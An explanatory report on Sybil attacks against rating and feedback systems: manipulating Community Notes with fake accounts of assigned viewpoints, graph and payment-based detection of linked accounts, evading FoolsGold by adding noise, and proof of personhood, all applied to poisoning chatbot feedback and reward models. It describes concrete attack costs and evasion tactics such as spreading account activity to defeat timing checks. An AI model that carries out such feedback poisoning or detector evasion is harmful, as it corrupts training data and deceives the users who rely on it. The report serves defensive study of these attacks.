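More like-minded raters would hardly help, because i_n can't rise above 0.29 however many people at +0.5 support the note. This is a strong defence against a simple Sybil attack, in which every account behaves the same way. But 14 average raters are enough to raise i_n to 0.40 if seven are on each side, so an attacker has good reason to create accounts that seem to disagree with each other.

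### Creating false disagreement

Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, tested such an attack in simulation. Since a rater's viewpoint score comes from past ratings, an attacker can set each account's viewpoint through the ratings it submits. They trained a small model to predict a note's scores from its text. Each of 100 simulated accounts then rated 100 existing notes as a person with its assigned viewpoint would. The accounts' viewpoint scores ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4, and when the accounts all support the same note, the Community Notes algorithm counts this as agreement between opposing sides.

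The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push real notes over the 0.40 threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, 7.0% needed fewer than ten more if the fake accounts covered the range from −0.4 to 0.4, and 10.7% did if they covered the full range from −1 to 1. Fewer than ten extra ratings could not push any note that raters had clearly judged unhelpful over the threshold.

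Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, based on ten phone plans at $3 each for a month and ten ratings at 5 cents each. This leaves out the 100 earlier ratings that gave each account its viewpoint, which would add $50 for ten accounts at the same rate. Automation could remove most of that expense, and the attacker can reuse the accounts on other notes.

An attacker could also exploit a flaw in the model. If all of a note's supporters have viewpoints near −0.5, a "not helpful" rating from someone at −1 can raise the note's score. The model fits a straight line through the ratings, and the score is the line's height at viewpoint zero. A low rating at −1 tilts the line so that it is higher at zero.

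In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) rebuilt the core model and measured attacks in both directions, using 10,000 notes for each. The table shows the share of notes an attacker could change with up to a given number of accounts.

| Attack | Accounts | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting a pending note shown | New | 0.1% | 2.1% | 32.1% | 69.5% |
| Getting a pending note shown | Established | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.3% | 66.5% |
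| Blocking a note that would be shown | New | 13.6% | 48.4% | 69.1% | 84.9% |
| Blocking a note that would be shown | Established | 24.4% | 66.4% | 82.9% | 92.6% |

Blocking a note is much easier, probably because many notes only just pass. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, the notes X had shown had a median score of 0.416. The reconstruction leaves out many of X's other safeguards, so an attack on the real system would probably need more accounts.

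People already try to block notes, and they don't need fake accounts to do it. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to mark a note on one of the channel's X posts as unhelpful. X had been showing the note, but it lost its helpful status after about a day. The reporters found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and another. They couldn't show that the appeal caused the change, but Laprevotte's figures suggest that a few subscribers who were also contributors would often have been enough to cause such a change.

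### Blocking a whole category of notes

A few accounts can block one note, but the number needed to block every note from one side grows with the total number of raters. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down any helpful note that favoured one side and otherwise rated honestly. When these made up about 20% of raters, the code blocked all the helpful notes on that side and treated the other side's notes much as before. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as little as 5% could be enough.

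Truong and colleagues also simulated hostile raters who marked down helpful notes of every kind without coordinating. The helpfulness filter removed most of these raters while they were fewer than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, they began to decide the verdicts, so their ratings matched the verdicts and the filter kept them.

X's public data from June 2025 included 1.15 million raters. If hostile raters were as active as everyone else, a hostile share of 5% to 20% would be about 58,000 to 231,000 people, far more than in the attacks on single notes.

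### What X added

Besides using the core model, X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way and can discard their ratings. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint line. This last requirement does little against Selvam and colleagues' attack, which creates accounts on both sides. The check for coordinated ratings works better when an attacker uses the same accounts on many notes.

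The researchers' main addition was a second score, which X calculates by asking randomly chosen contributors to rate a note. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note. An attacker can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asks 1% of accounts, the attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts, and the cost per note rises from $30 to about $3,000. Contributors can still rate whatever they like, so X gets this protection without giving up most of its ratings.

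### Good notes that never appear

These protections keep many honest notes off the site. Selvam and colleagues report that volunteers had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Only 7.9% had a helpful verdict, 4.0% had an unhelpful one, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Many of those notes were probably poor or unnecessary, so the figures don't show how many good ones X missed.

Laprevotte found that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note, so a good note with few ratings can't pass. Of about 530,000 waiting notes that passed the other main checks, 34% had good enough ratings but too few of them. Among the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69% had received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first three days.

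In the simulations by Truong and colleagues, the system usually held back more than 40% of genuinely helpful notes even when every rater was honest. ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found that accurate notes about politically charged events often went unpublished. When X added a helpful note to a misleading post, the median delay was more than 15 hours.

Laprevotte proposes showing a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already shown. The comparison uses eight measures, including support and opposition from each side. In a replay of ten months of data, this rule added about 36,000 notes to the 92,000 that X had shown. Randomly chosen raters judged the added notes about as helpful as those that X showed but the rule would have missed.

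Under the rule, one established account could have blocked 5.6% of notes instead of 24.4%, but five such accounts could have gotten 17.7% of pending notes shown instead of 4.0%. Requiring fewer ratings makes both honest and dishonest notes easier to get shown and harder to block.

### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose notes, which people still rate. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that a year later X was showing 86% more new notes a day. In June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Of the posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI.

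AI writers also have to earn their influence. Each needs an X account with a verified email address and phone number, and its 50 most recent notes must pass automatic checks before people see any of them. After that, its daily note limit depends on its hit rate, so a writer that posts many bad notes loses most of its access. The hit rate is the number of helpful notes minus the number of unhelpful ones, divided by the total. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500.

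These AI writers make Community Notes more like a chatbot that learns from its users. X trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful, so ratings on one note can affect later notes. Manipulated verdicts could enter the training data like any others, though Miller and colleagues don't describe such an attack.

X's AI writer also deletes its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. It can do this after only three or four ratings if the confidence of its prediction is high enough, so a few hostile early raters might get a good note removed before others see it. Since February 2026, Grok has also drafted notes that contributors improve through ratings and written suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026). An attacker could use the suggestions to influence the wording directly.

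### What an age rule buys

X's six-month rule makes an attacker plan ahead. Someone who wants to influence notes about an event next week can't open new accounts to do it. The delay also gives X time to find fake accounts. At the rate Google closed bought accounts in 2014, only about one in 900 would last six months. However, accounts that survive the first month are probably harder to detect.

The rule is much less effective against farmed accounts, which an attacker can prepare in advance or buy. Once an account is old enough, its age gives no further protection.

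The delay also excludes honest newcomers. If a chatbot doubles its users every six months, a six-month minimum account age excludes half of its users, including most people in countries where the service has just launched. The company could store newcomers' ratings and use them once the accounts are old enough, provided they are still in good standing.

Wikipedia combines a shorter wait with a minimum number of edits. On the English edition, an account generally needs four days and ten edits before it can change lightly protected pages, and 30 days and 500 edits for some of the most disputed subjects. An attacker can make hundreds of trivial edits to qualify, but other editors can see them and administrators can withdraw the access. A low threshold also works for Wikipedia because anyone can reverse a bad edit in seconds, whereas a chatbot company can't easily remove a poisoned rating from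 a trained model.

Reddit relies more on behaviour. Its Contributor Quality Score places each account in one of five levels, based on the account's past actions, signals about its network and location, and security steps such as verifying an email address. Moderators can automatically hold back posts from accounts with low scores. Reddit doesn't publish the formula, which makes the score harder to game but leaves honest users unsure how to improve it. A score designed to catch spam may also miss an account that misbehaves on only one subject.

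### Could a chatbot company use viewpoint scores?

A chatbot company could use the same model, but most of its ratings are too sparse. The model can separate quality from viewpoint only if many people rate the same item and each person rates many items. In X's data from June 2025, the average note had 71 ratings and the average rater had made 115. A chatbot's answer usually gets at most one rating, and visitors to Chatbot Arena cast an average of 3.5 votes each.

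The company would have to create items that many users rate, for instance by showing the same prompt and answers to randomly chosen users. If 10,000 users each rated 20 answers, the company could collect 20 ratings on each of 10,000 answers. It could then train a reward model on the answers' viewpoint-adjusted scores. The company could also keep its data private, whereas X publishes its data, which lets outsiders calculate the viewpoints of notes and accounts.

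The company would also need to know what its users disagree about. On X the main division is political, but chatbot users may differ more over length or tone. Selvam and colleagues warn that a model with several viewpoint lines might start to select for agreement between people who prefer different writing styles, which is little evidence of whether an answer is fair. The company could include political questions among the shared items so that the main line reflects political differences.

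Viewpoint scores would be most useful against a campaign to give a chatbot a political slant, since support from one side would count for little. They would help less against flattery, which people of all political views enjoy, or insecure code, which most users can't recognise. They also offer little protection when an attacker promotes an obscure product, because users have no political reason to disagree about it and the attacker can prepare accounts on both sides for a few dollars each.

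## Finding linked accounts, from Digg votes to reviews of AI agents

One person can own accounts that seem to disagree about politics. If a company knew which accounts shared an owner, it could count them as one, and an attacker would gain nothing by opening more. Researchers first looked for signs of shared ownership in friendships between accounts, and more recently in payments.

### Friendships as evidence

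In a graph of a social network, each account is a point and each friendship is an edge between two points. An attacker can create any number of Sybils and make them all friends with one another. Edges between Sybils and honest accounts, called attack edges, are harder to get because an honest person has to accept each one. A large group of Sybils may therefore have only a few edges to the rest of the network.

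Yu, Gibbons and colleagues used this bottleneck in *SybilLimit* to decide which accounts to admit. Each account sends out many routes that pass from friend to friend, and an honest account accepts a stranger if one of the stranger's routes meets one of its own. In a well-connected network of n accounts, a route can end almost anywhere after about log n steps, so the routes of two honest accounts usually meet.

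A Sybil's route can reach honest accounts only by crossing an attack edge, which is a link between a Sybil and an honest account. Every account forwards routes by a fixed rule, so routes that arrive through the same link follow the same path from there and differ only in how many steps they have left. Since a route has only about log n steps, each attack edge lets in at most O(log n) Sybils, however many the attacker creates.

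In a simulated network of a million honest accounts, SybilLimit accepted about ten Sybils per attack edge, compared with nearly 2,000 for Yu and colleagues' earlier method. An attacker would need almost 100,000 friendships with honest people before the accepted Sybils outnumbered the honest accounts. They also proved that no method based on the same property can improve on SybilLimit by more than a factor of order log n.

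The guarantee holds only if honest users are well connected. Yu's team tested three real networks and found that routes of 10 to 20 steps were long enough. But *Iolaus* (Molavi Kakhki, Kliman-Silver and Mislove, 2013) cites later measurements that cast doubt on this. In a network of loosely connected communities, the test may accept many Sybils or reject honest users.

### Counting votes on a ten-account graph

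Tran, Min and colleagues presented SumUp, a system for deciding which votes on a single item should count, in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*. SumUp starts from one trusted account, the vote collector. Each counted vote needs a path of trust from the collector to the voter, and each link on the path can carry a limited number of votes. If an attack edge (a link from an honest account to a Sybil) can carry one vote, only one vote gets through it, however many Sybils are behind it.

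If every link carried only one vote, a collector who trusted two people could count only two votes. SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the collector by handing out tickets. The collector divides the tickets among the accounts it trusts. Each of these accounts keeps one ticket and passes the rest to accounts one step further out. A link's capacity is the number of tickets it carried plus one, except that the collector's own links don't get the extra one.

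An example graph has a collector, five honest users (A to E) and four Sybils. The collector trusts A and B, A trusts C and D, and B trusts E. One Sybil has tricked E into trusting it, and that Sybil trusts the other three. C, D, E and all four Sybils vote.

| | No tickets, every link carries 1 | 4 tickets | 8 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector to A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Collector to B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
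| A to C | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A to D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B to E | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| E to the first Sybil (attack edge) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Honest votes counted | 1 or 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Sybil votes counted | 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 |

With four tickets, B receives two, keeps one and passes one to E, who has none left for the Sybil. All three honest votes and one fake vote count. With eight tickets, two reach the attack edge and let three fake votes through.

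SumUp starts with 100 tickets and doubles the number whenever the votes it has collected exceed half the tickets. On a network of several hundred thousand accounts, the tickets usually run out before they reach an attack edge. In simulations on networks from YouTube and Flickr, SumUp counted about one fake vote per attack edge and more than 90% of honest votes, as long as fewer than 1% of honest users voted. On the YouTube network, SybilLimit let in about 30 fake votes per attack edge.

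SumUp limits fake votes much less effectively when the collector is close to the attacker. When one of the collector's four links led directly to a Sybil, the attacker cast 800 votes against 400 honest ones. If the collector reports bad votes, SumUp reduces the capacity of the links that carried them. After one report, the attacker could cast only 97 votes on the next item.

### Signs of manipulation on Digg

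Tran and colleagues then applied SumUp to Digg, the news-voting site from the DSybil study. They used the account of Digg's founder as the collector and recounted the votes that had put about 137,000 articles on the front page. SumUp should have counted at least 90% of the votes on an honest article. For about 800 articles it counted fewer than half of the votes, and the researchers checked random samples of these articles by hand.

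| Share of votes SumUp counted | Articles | No obvious attack, out of 30 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 41 | 10 |
| Under 30% | 131 | 14 |
| Under 40% | 300 | 14 |
| Under 50% | 800 | 15 |

The most common warning sign was that over 30% of an article's voters had registered on the day it was submitted. The strongest evidence came from five articles on which one voter was linked to about 30 others, whose accounts all had similar usernames and were created on the day of submission. Articles with a low share of counted votes also received more negative votes after reaching the front page.

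About half of the flagged articles still showed no obvious attack. Most of these had lost votes because unusually many came from accounts outside the main network, most of which had no followers. Sybils and honest newcomers both often have no followers, so SumUp's count alone can't tell the two groups apart.

### Sybils that befriended strangers

Friendship-based defences assume that Sybils cluster together and that few honest people will befriend them. Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, using about 668,000 Sybils that the Chinese social network Renren had caught. At least 70% of them had no link to any other Sybil.

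The rest didn't form isolated clusters either. The largest connected group had 63,541 Sybils, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to honest users. That is an average of about 155 attack edges per Sybil, so SumUp's allowance of one fake vote per attack edge would have allowed many votes per Sybil.

The Sybils got these links by sending friend requests to popular users, often using an attractive profile photo. Users accepted 79% of requests from honest accounts and only 26% of those from Sybils, but software can send enough requests to make up for the rejections. Links between Sybils appeared at random points in an account's life, which suggests that the attackers' software linked them by accident.

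### Too few votes on each item

Even when attack edges are scarce, the limit helps only if many honest people vote on the same item. If an attacker had five attack edges, SumUp would let through about five fake votes. Those would hardly matter among the 862 votes that an average front-page article on Digg received, but they would make up 20% of the total on an item with 20 honest votes. At ten Sybils per attack edge, SybilLimit would let through 50 fake votes, or 71% of the total on that smaller item.

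Many items have few ratings. Molavi Kakhki and colleagues collected all the ratings for businesses in Boston and San Francisco on the review site Yelp, and only 8% of the businesses had more than 100 ratings. A chatbot's answer usually gets at most one.

Iolaus weights each rater by how much trust can flow from that rater to the person reading the ratings. An attacker's total weight can't exceed the number of attack edges, and honest raters compete for the same capacity. In simulations on the YouTube network, Sybils had less influence under Iolaus than under SumUp.

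Iolaus also replaces each rating with its rank among everything the same person has rated. If a user has given n ratings, the one in place i from the bottom becomes

$$\frac{i-0.5}{n}$$

and tied ratings share their average. Somebody who has given a single five-star rating therefore contributes 0.5, exactly the middle of the scale. So does every rating from somebody who gives five stars to everything, which makes it less useful to buy praise from people who rarely write reviews.

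A chatbot company could apply this rule without a friendship graph, and an account that gave only thumbs-up would have no effect. Honest users who leave feedback only when they are pleased would also lose their influence. The rule wouldn't stop the MIT attack, in which the attacker rates about half the answers up and half down. The attacker's thumbs-up would count as 0.75 and the thumbs-down as 0.25.

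### What a chatbot company can link instead

Chatbot users don't normally have friends lists. A company could record who invited whom, but Yu and colleagues warn that an honest person may also introduce many others. The company therefore has to use the traces people leave when they use their accounts, such as a shared payment card. Such a link counts against the accounts because it suggests that they have the same owner, whereas a friendship with an honest user counts in an account's favour.

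**Devices and payment cards.** A website can recognise a browser by a stored cookie or by a combination of details such as its fonts and screen size. Attackers can clear or change these. A payment card is harder to replace, but most free accounts don't have one on file. As with phone numbers, attackers have to pay extra to keep their accounts from being linked.

**Timing.** Suppose two people each use a chatbot during 20 of the 720 hours in a month. If they choose the hours at random, they will overlap in about 0.6 of them on average. If both choose only from office hours, about 170 a month, they will overlap in about 2.4. Two accounts that overlap in 15 hours almost certainly have something in common, but it could be a timetable rather than an owner. An attacker can easily reduce the overlap by spreading the accounts' activity across the day.

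AI personas can word every prompt differently, so a search for copied text will miss them. But some attacks need many prompts about the same thing. In the MIT attack, each prompt had to contain the false claim, so a company could group prompts by meaning and look for unusual claims that recur. Coding attacks are harder to find this way, because an insecure setting can appear in answers to many unrelated prompts.

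The company can compare how accounts click through the site. An honest user may read an answer, copy part of it and ask a follow-up question, while a simple program may rate each answer after the same short delay. The survey agents described earlier already imitate human pauses and mouse movements, so this comparison works best against simple programs.

Renren's detector shows how accurate behavioural signals can be. Yang and colleagues measured how often accounts sent friend requests, how many of those requests people accepted, and whether an account's friends knew one another. In a test on 1,000 Sybils and 1,000 honest accounts, the detector caught 98.99% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.66% of the honest accounts. Three simple thresholds did almost as well, and a version that adjusted its thresholds automatically helped Renren ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

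When Sybils are rare, even a low error rate means that many flagged accounts are honest. If 10,000 of a million accounts are fake, the detector catches about 9,900 of them but also flags about 6,500 honest users, who make up 40% of everyone flagged. Renren had found the test Sybils with its older methods, so the result is weak evidence that the detector catches fakes those methods missed. All three signals also depend on Sybils needing to make friends, and fake users of a chatbot don't need to.

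### Who funded the reviewers

Public payment records offer another way to find linked accounts. ERC-8004 is a standard for registries where AI agents list themselves so that people and other agents can find and hire them. The registries are on blockchains, the public ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. Anyone can review an agent except its registered owner or operator, but the owner can get around this rule by reviewing from a new wallet, the blockchain equivalent of an account.

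Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected all of the more than 150,000 reviews on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. A review cost only the network fee, a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. With scores limited to 100, one extra top rating was enough to lift the median agent's average above 90.

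The fee also helps reveal linked accounts, because a new wallet is empty until somebody sends it money, and the ledger records who did. The researchers traced each reviewer back through the chain of first funders. If wallet F first funded reviewers 1 and 2, and reviewer 2 first funded reviewer 3, they put all three reviewers in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same wallet had funded reviewers on more than one.

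| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Reviews flagged | Rated agents left with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% of 618 | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% of 76 | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% of 3,073 | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Removing the flagged reviews left so many agents without a rating because most agents had very few reviews to begin with. Agents averaged between 2.0 and 6.8 reviews, depending on the blockchain. The largest groups had moved from agent to agent, leaving the same few scores and labels on each. On Base, 24,822 agents had no reviews from anyone else.

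A shared funder, like a shared phone number, doesn't prove common control. A cryptocurrency exchange can pay thousands of unrelated customers from one wallet, which would make them all look linked. Xiong and colleagues ignored money that came from smart contracts, which are programs that run on the blockchain, but an exchange can also pay from an ordinary wallet. They describe the groups as candidates and rely on the repeated scores and labels as further evidence.

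Removing the flagged reviews affected scores differently on each blockchain. Among agents that kept some reviews, the median agent's score fell by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect if the reviewers were promoting agents. It rose by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed on Base. Some of the flagged reviews may therefore have come from services that rate agents automatically, with no plan to promote them.

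Few reviewers seem to have been customers. Between 98.7% and 100% of reviews included no evidence of a payment or a completed task, and only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment that agents usually accept. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry limit the influence of each funder or group. A group of 50 wallets could then still count as one reviewer. If the grouping is wrong, this does less harm than deleting all the group's reviews.

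### Ratings that follow payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) rates services using payments instead of reviews. It used 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets AI agents pay for online services. The median payment was one cent. To rate a service for a particular buyer, Anduin looks for a path of payments from a service the buyer already pays, through that service's other customers, to the new services those customers pay for.

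In the researchers' example, a buyer has paid $4 to a familiar service. One other customer has paid $8 to that service and $8 to a new one, and a second has paid $1 to each. The basic version rates the new service at $4, because the trust passed on can't exceed what the buyer has spent. The version that did best in tests multiplies the buyer's $4 by the number of customers who used both services, which is two, for a rating of $8.

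An attacker can move money between their own wallets for little more than the fee, so payments from Sybils to the attacker's own service cost almost nothing. But each path also needs a payment from a Sybil to a service the buyer already trusts, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. If the Sybils spend a total of m dollars at such services, the rating that buyer b sees for the attacker's service p* is at most

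$$\Pi(b, p^*) \le m$$

however many Sybils there are. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any of the services the buyer already uses.

Ramji and colleagues calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to promote a service to 813 real buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331. They compared Anduin with a similarity rule that counts the customers two services share.

| Position reached for all 813 buyers | Similarity rule | Anduin | Ratio |
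|---|---|---|---|
| First | $358 | $8,259 | 23 |
| Top 5 | $138 | $1,661 | 12 |
| Top 10 | $100 | $1,145 | 11 |
| Top 25 | $50 | $554 | 11 |

Reaching first place under Anduin cost 20% of what the buyers had spent. Anduin gave up little accuracy to achieve this. Its top-ranked service was the next new one the buyer paid for in 22.8% of cases, compared with 23.2% for the similarity rule. These percentages measure how well the ratings predict purchases, which may differ from how well they identify good services.

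A targeted attack is much cheaper. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, but taking first place in that buyer's list cost $291. The calculation also treats money spent at trusted services as lost, so an attacker who needed those services anyway would pay much less for the influence.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) uses a similar network to limit how much money buyers can lose. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to an attacker's agents, at most $20 can be at risk at any time, even if the attacker's agents claim to trust one another with thousands. In tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is too much for the one-cent purchases typical of x402.

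Neither system transfers directly to a chatbot, because subscribers all pay the same company and their payments don't form paths from one user to another. The designs still suggest checking whether an attacker's accounts can create any given signal of trust among themselves, as they easily can with invitations, messages and approving votes.

### How noise defeated a similarity test

When a company has no payment records, it can look for accounts that behave too much alike. An experiment with hospital data shows how this can go wrong. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) divided the records of 546,028 hospital admissions among ten simulated hospitals. Using federated learning, each hospital proposed changes to a shared model that predicted which patients would die in hospital. Sybils posing as extra hospitals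 joined in the tenth round and sent harmful changes.

One defence, FoolsGold, compares the changes each participant has sent over time and gives less weight to participants whose changes are too similar. It gave no weight to Sybils that all sent the same random changes, and the model's AUROC stayed at 0.888 even when Sybils made up 60% of the participants.

The researchers then added independent random noise to each Sybil's changes. If σ is the size of the noise relative to the shared part, the expected similarity between two Sybils is about

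$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where 1 means identical. The table shows what happened with ten Sybils and ten honest hospitals. The median is a rival defence that takes the middle value of each proposed change.

| Noise σ | Similarity between Sybils | AUROC with FoolsGold | AUROC with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.888 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.893 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.893 | 0.500 |
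| 1 | 0.50 | Failed | 0.792 |

At the highest noise level, the honest hospitals resembled one another more than the Sybils did, because they were all learning the same task from similar patients. FoolsGold therefore treated the hospitals as the suspicious group. In a run with only five Sybils, their share of the total weight rose from about a third to 100% within 16 rounds, and the AUROC fell to 0.464, slightly worse than guessing.

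The noise needed to get past FoolsGold made the attack weaker against the median, because random differences partly cancel out. No single noise level defeated every defence, but an attacker who knows which defence a company uses can choose the right level. FoolsGold caught Sybils that trained on real records with the outcomes reversed, because they shared a goal and sent similar changes. Sybils promoting one false claim on a chatbot might be caught the same way, but a few ratings offer far less to compare than a hospital's changes to a whole model.

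Tertulino and colleagues had more success when they checked who the participants were. Admitting only hospitals with a credential from a trusted body kept out every Sybil, whatever it sent. The credential check didn't stop two real hospitals from reversing their own data, which cut the average AUROC to 0.411, but adding the median stopped this attack.

### Honest groups that look coordinated

If a teacher asked 30 pupils to open chatbot accounts and research the same topic, the accounts would start on the same day, use the same school network and perhaps the same laptops, and send similar prompts within the same hour. Nearly every signal described above would link them, although they belong to 30 different people. Accounts opened in call centres, libraries and training courses can look much the same.

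Requiring several signals before flagging an account protects honest users less when the signals share a cause. If two independent signals each flag 5% of honest users by mistake, only 0.25% will trigger both. But pupils in one classroom trigger all the signals for the same reason, so each extra signal adds little new evidence. The ratings themselves are more informative. Pupils will probably disagree about which answers are good and later use the chatbot for different things, while accounts in a poisoning campaign have to rate its target the same way.

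How a company treats linked accounts matters as much as how it detects them. Suppose each pupil gives five ratings, making 150 in total, and an attacker with 40 linked accounts gives 200. If the company deletes every linked group, the pupils lose all their influence. If it instead accepts at most ten ratings from each group, the attacker loses 95% of the poisoned ratings and the class keeps some influence. The group limit works like the per-user cap, and each rating counts toward both.

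Losing most of one class's ratings could matter in a language with few speakers, where a single school might supply much of the feedback. The company could set a higher limit for such languages and have people check more of the groups.

The pupils probably wouldn't notice that their ratings no longer counted, so few would complain, and the company couldn't use complaints to estimate how often it was wrong. It would have to inspect a random sample of flagged groups, as Tran and colleagues did with Digg's articles.

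## World ID and other proofs of personhood

A proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same system. It doesn't have to include a name. An ordinary login shows only that the same account has returned. A chatbot company sees devices and networks but can't count the people using them, so a school class can look like a single attacker. With proofs of personhood, 30 pupils would present 30 different proofs, while one attacker with 40 accounts would have to present the same proof 40 times.

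The best-known system is World ID, from a project formerly called Worldcoin. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded the project. In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) explained its reasoning that AI will make it almost impossible to tell people from bots, so people need a way to prove they are human. The project planned to put large numbers of iris scanners, called Orbs, in public places around the world.

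### From an iris scan to a nullifier

World has changed its design several times, but enrolment and use have followed roughly these steps:

1. The user installs an app, which creates a random private key and stores it on the phone.
2. An Orb photographs the user's face and irises, checks that the user is human and turns the iris image into an iris code.
3. World compares this iris code with those of everyone already enrolled and looks for a match.
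4. If there is none, World adds a public value derived from the private key to a list of enrolled people.
5. When a service asks for proof, the phone performs a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation which shows that its key belongs to somebody on the list without revealing who.

The phone also sends the service a number called a nullifier. WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of World's white paper, describes how the phone computes it from the private key and the context in which the user is proving personhood:

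$$\text{nullifier} = H(\text{private key},\ \text{service},\ \text{action})$$

The hash function H always gives the same output for the same input but is impractical to reverse. A person who repeats an action therefore always produces the same nullifier, as Nethermind's *Nullifier tracking* explains, and a different action produces a different one. Two services can't discover that they share a user by comparing their nullifiers.

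The uniqueness check in step 3 gets harder as the system grows. If each comparison wrongly matches two different people with probability f, and N people have already enrolled, the chance that World turns away an honest newcomer is about

$$1 - (1-f)^N$$

Suppose f is one in 10 billion. World would turn away about 0.12% of newcomers with 12 million people enrolled, and about 9.5% with a billion enrolled. It could demand a closer match before rejecting anyone, but more people would then be able to enrol twice.

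Comparing iris codes also requires somebody to hold them. In an older design, described in WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, the company Tools for Humanity compared the codes on its own server. World later split each iris code into fragments held by separate parties, who can compare codes together without any of them seeing a whole one. The security firm Least Authority reviewed the first version of this split-code protocol. Its *Worldcoin MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check Final Audit Report* noted that the software did not yet encrypt the queries carrying the fragments, which full privacy would require, and that the protocol had no formal security proof.

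### One limit per person

A chatbot company could use the nullifier to apply its per-user cap to people instead of accounts. It would define an action such as "rate an answer" and store the nullifier with each rating. Ratings from two accounts with the same nullifier would count toward the same cap.

World's software has supported something close to this for years. According to Worldcoin's *Technical Reference*, an older guide for developers, each person can by default verify only once for each action, but the developer can set a higher limit. The phone can also include a message in the proof. If that message were the rating, nobody who intercepted the proof could attach it to a different rating.

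In the earlier attack budget, 40 accounts were enough because each could contribute five items. If the limit applied to each person instead of each account, one person with 40 accounts could contribute only five items in total. The attacker would need 40 enrolled people, or 4,000 if the company trained on a random 1% of its feedback.

The choice of action trades privacy against security. If the action never changes, the company can build a record of everything one person has rated, across all their accounts. If the company starts a new action every month, it can't use nullifiers to connect one month's ratings with the next, but the cap also resets each month. One attacker could then submit 200 items in 40 months, and ten people could do it in four.

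World ID 4.0 was released in April 2026. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that nullifiers are now single-use, and that people can use a World ID on several devices and recover it if they lose it. To recognise a returning user, a service can use a session identifier, which docs.rs' *world-id-primitives 0.9.0* documents as part of World's published software. A chatbot company would probably check for duplicates once, when a user first signs up to give feedback, and then rely on the session.

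Chatbot users are not anonymous just because a proof of personhood hides their identity. People mention their jobs, families and home towns in conversation, so a company that keeps the conversation may be able to work out who wrote it.

### Enrolment, partners and AI agents

By World's own count, about 12 million people had enrolled at an Orb by the spring of 2025, and the total has probably grown since. A chatbot with 500 million users that accepted ratings only from those 12 million would exclude at least 97.6% of its users. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (April 2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

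World has since tried to make its ID useful in more places. It released the new protocol as open-source software so that any app can accept the ID, and launched integrations with Zoom and DocuSign. Axios noted that much of the April announcement repackaged ideas World had introduced before.

The same is partly true of "World ID for banking and finance", which co-founder Alex Blania presented in Las Vegas in October. According to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026), it combines three existing products: the World ID app, World ID for Zoom and AgentKit. World says it will help banks confirm that a real person is behind a transaction, a customer's request or a video call. The Zoom product became generally available at the same time.

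AgentKit matters most for feedback. It lets an enrolled person delegate their World ID to an AI agent, which can then prove to a website that it acts for a unique human. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw among the agents people can connect. According to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, one person can authorise several agents, but a website can still tell that they all belong to the same person.

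A company that accepted such agents could count all their ratings towards their owner's cap, so 50 agents would have no more influence than one. But the company would have no evidence that the owner had read any of the answers. That may not matter for shopping, where the owner only has to approve the result, but a rating is supposed to record what a person thought.

### X's test for flagged accounts

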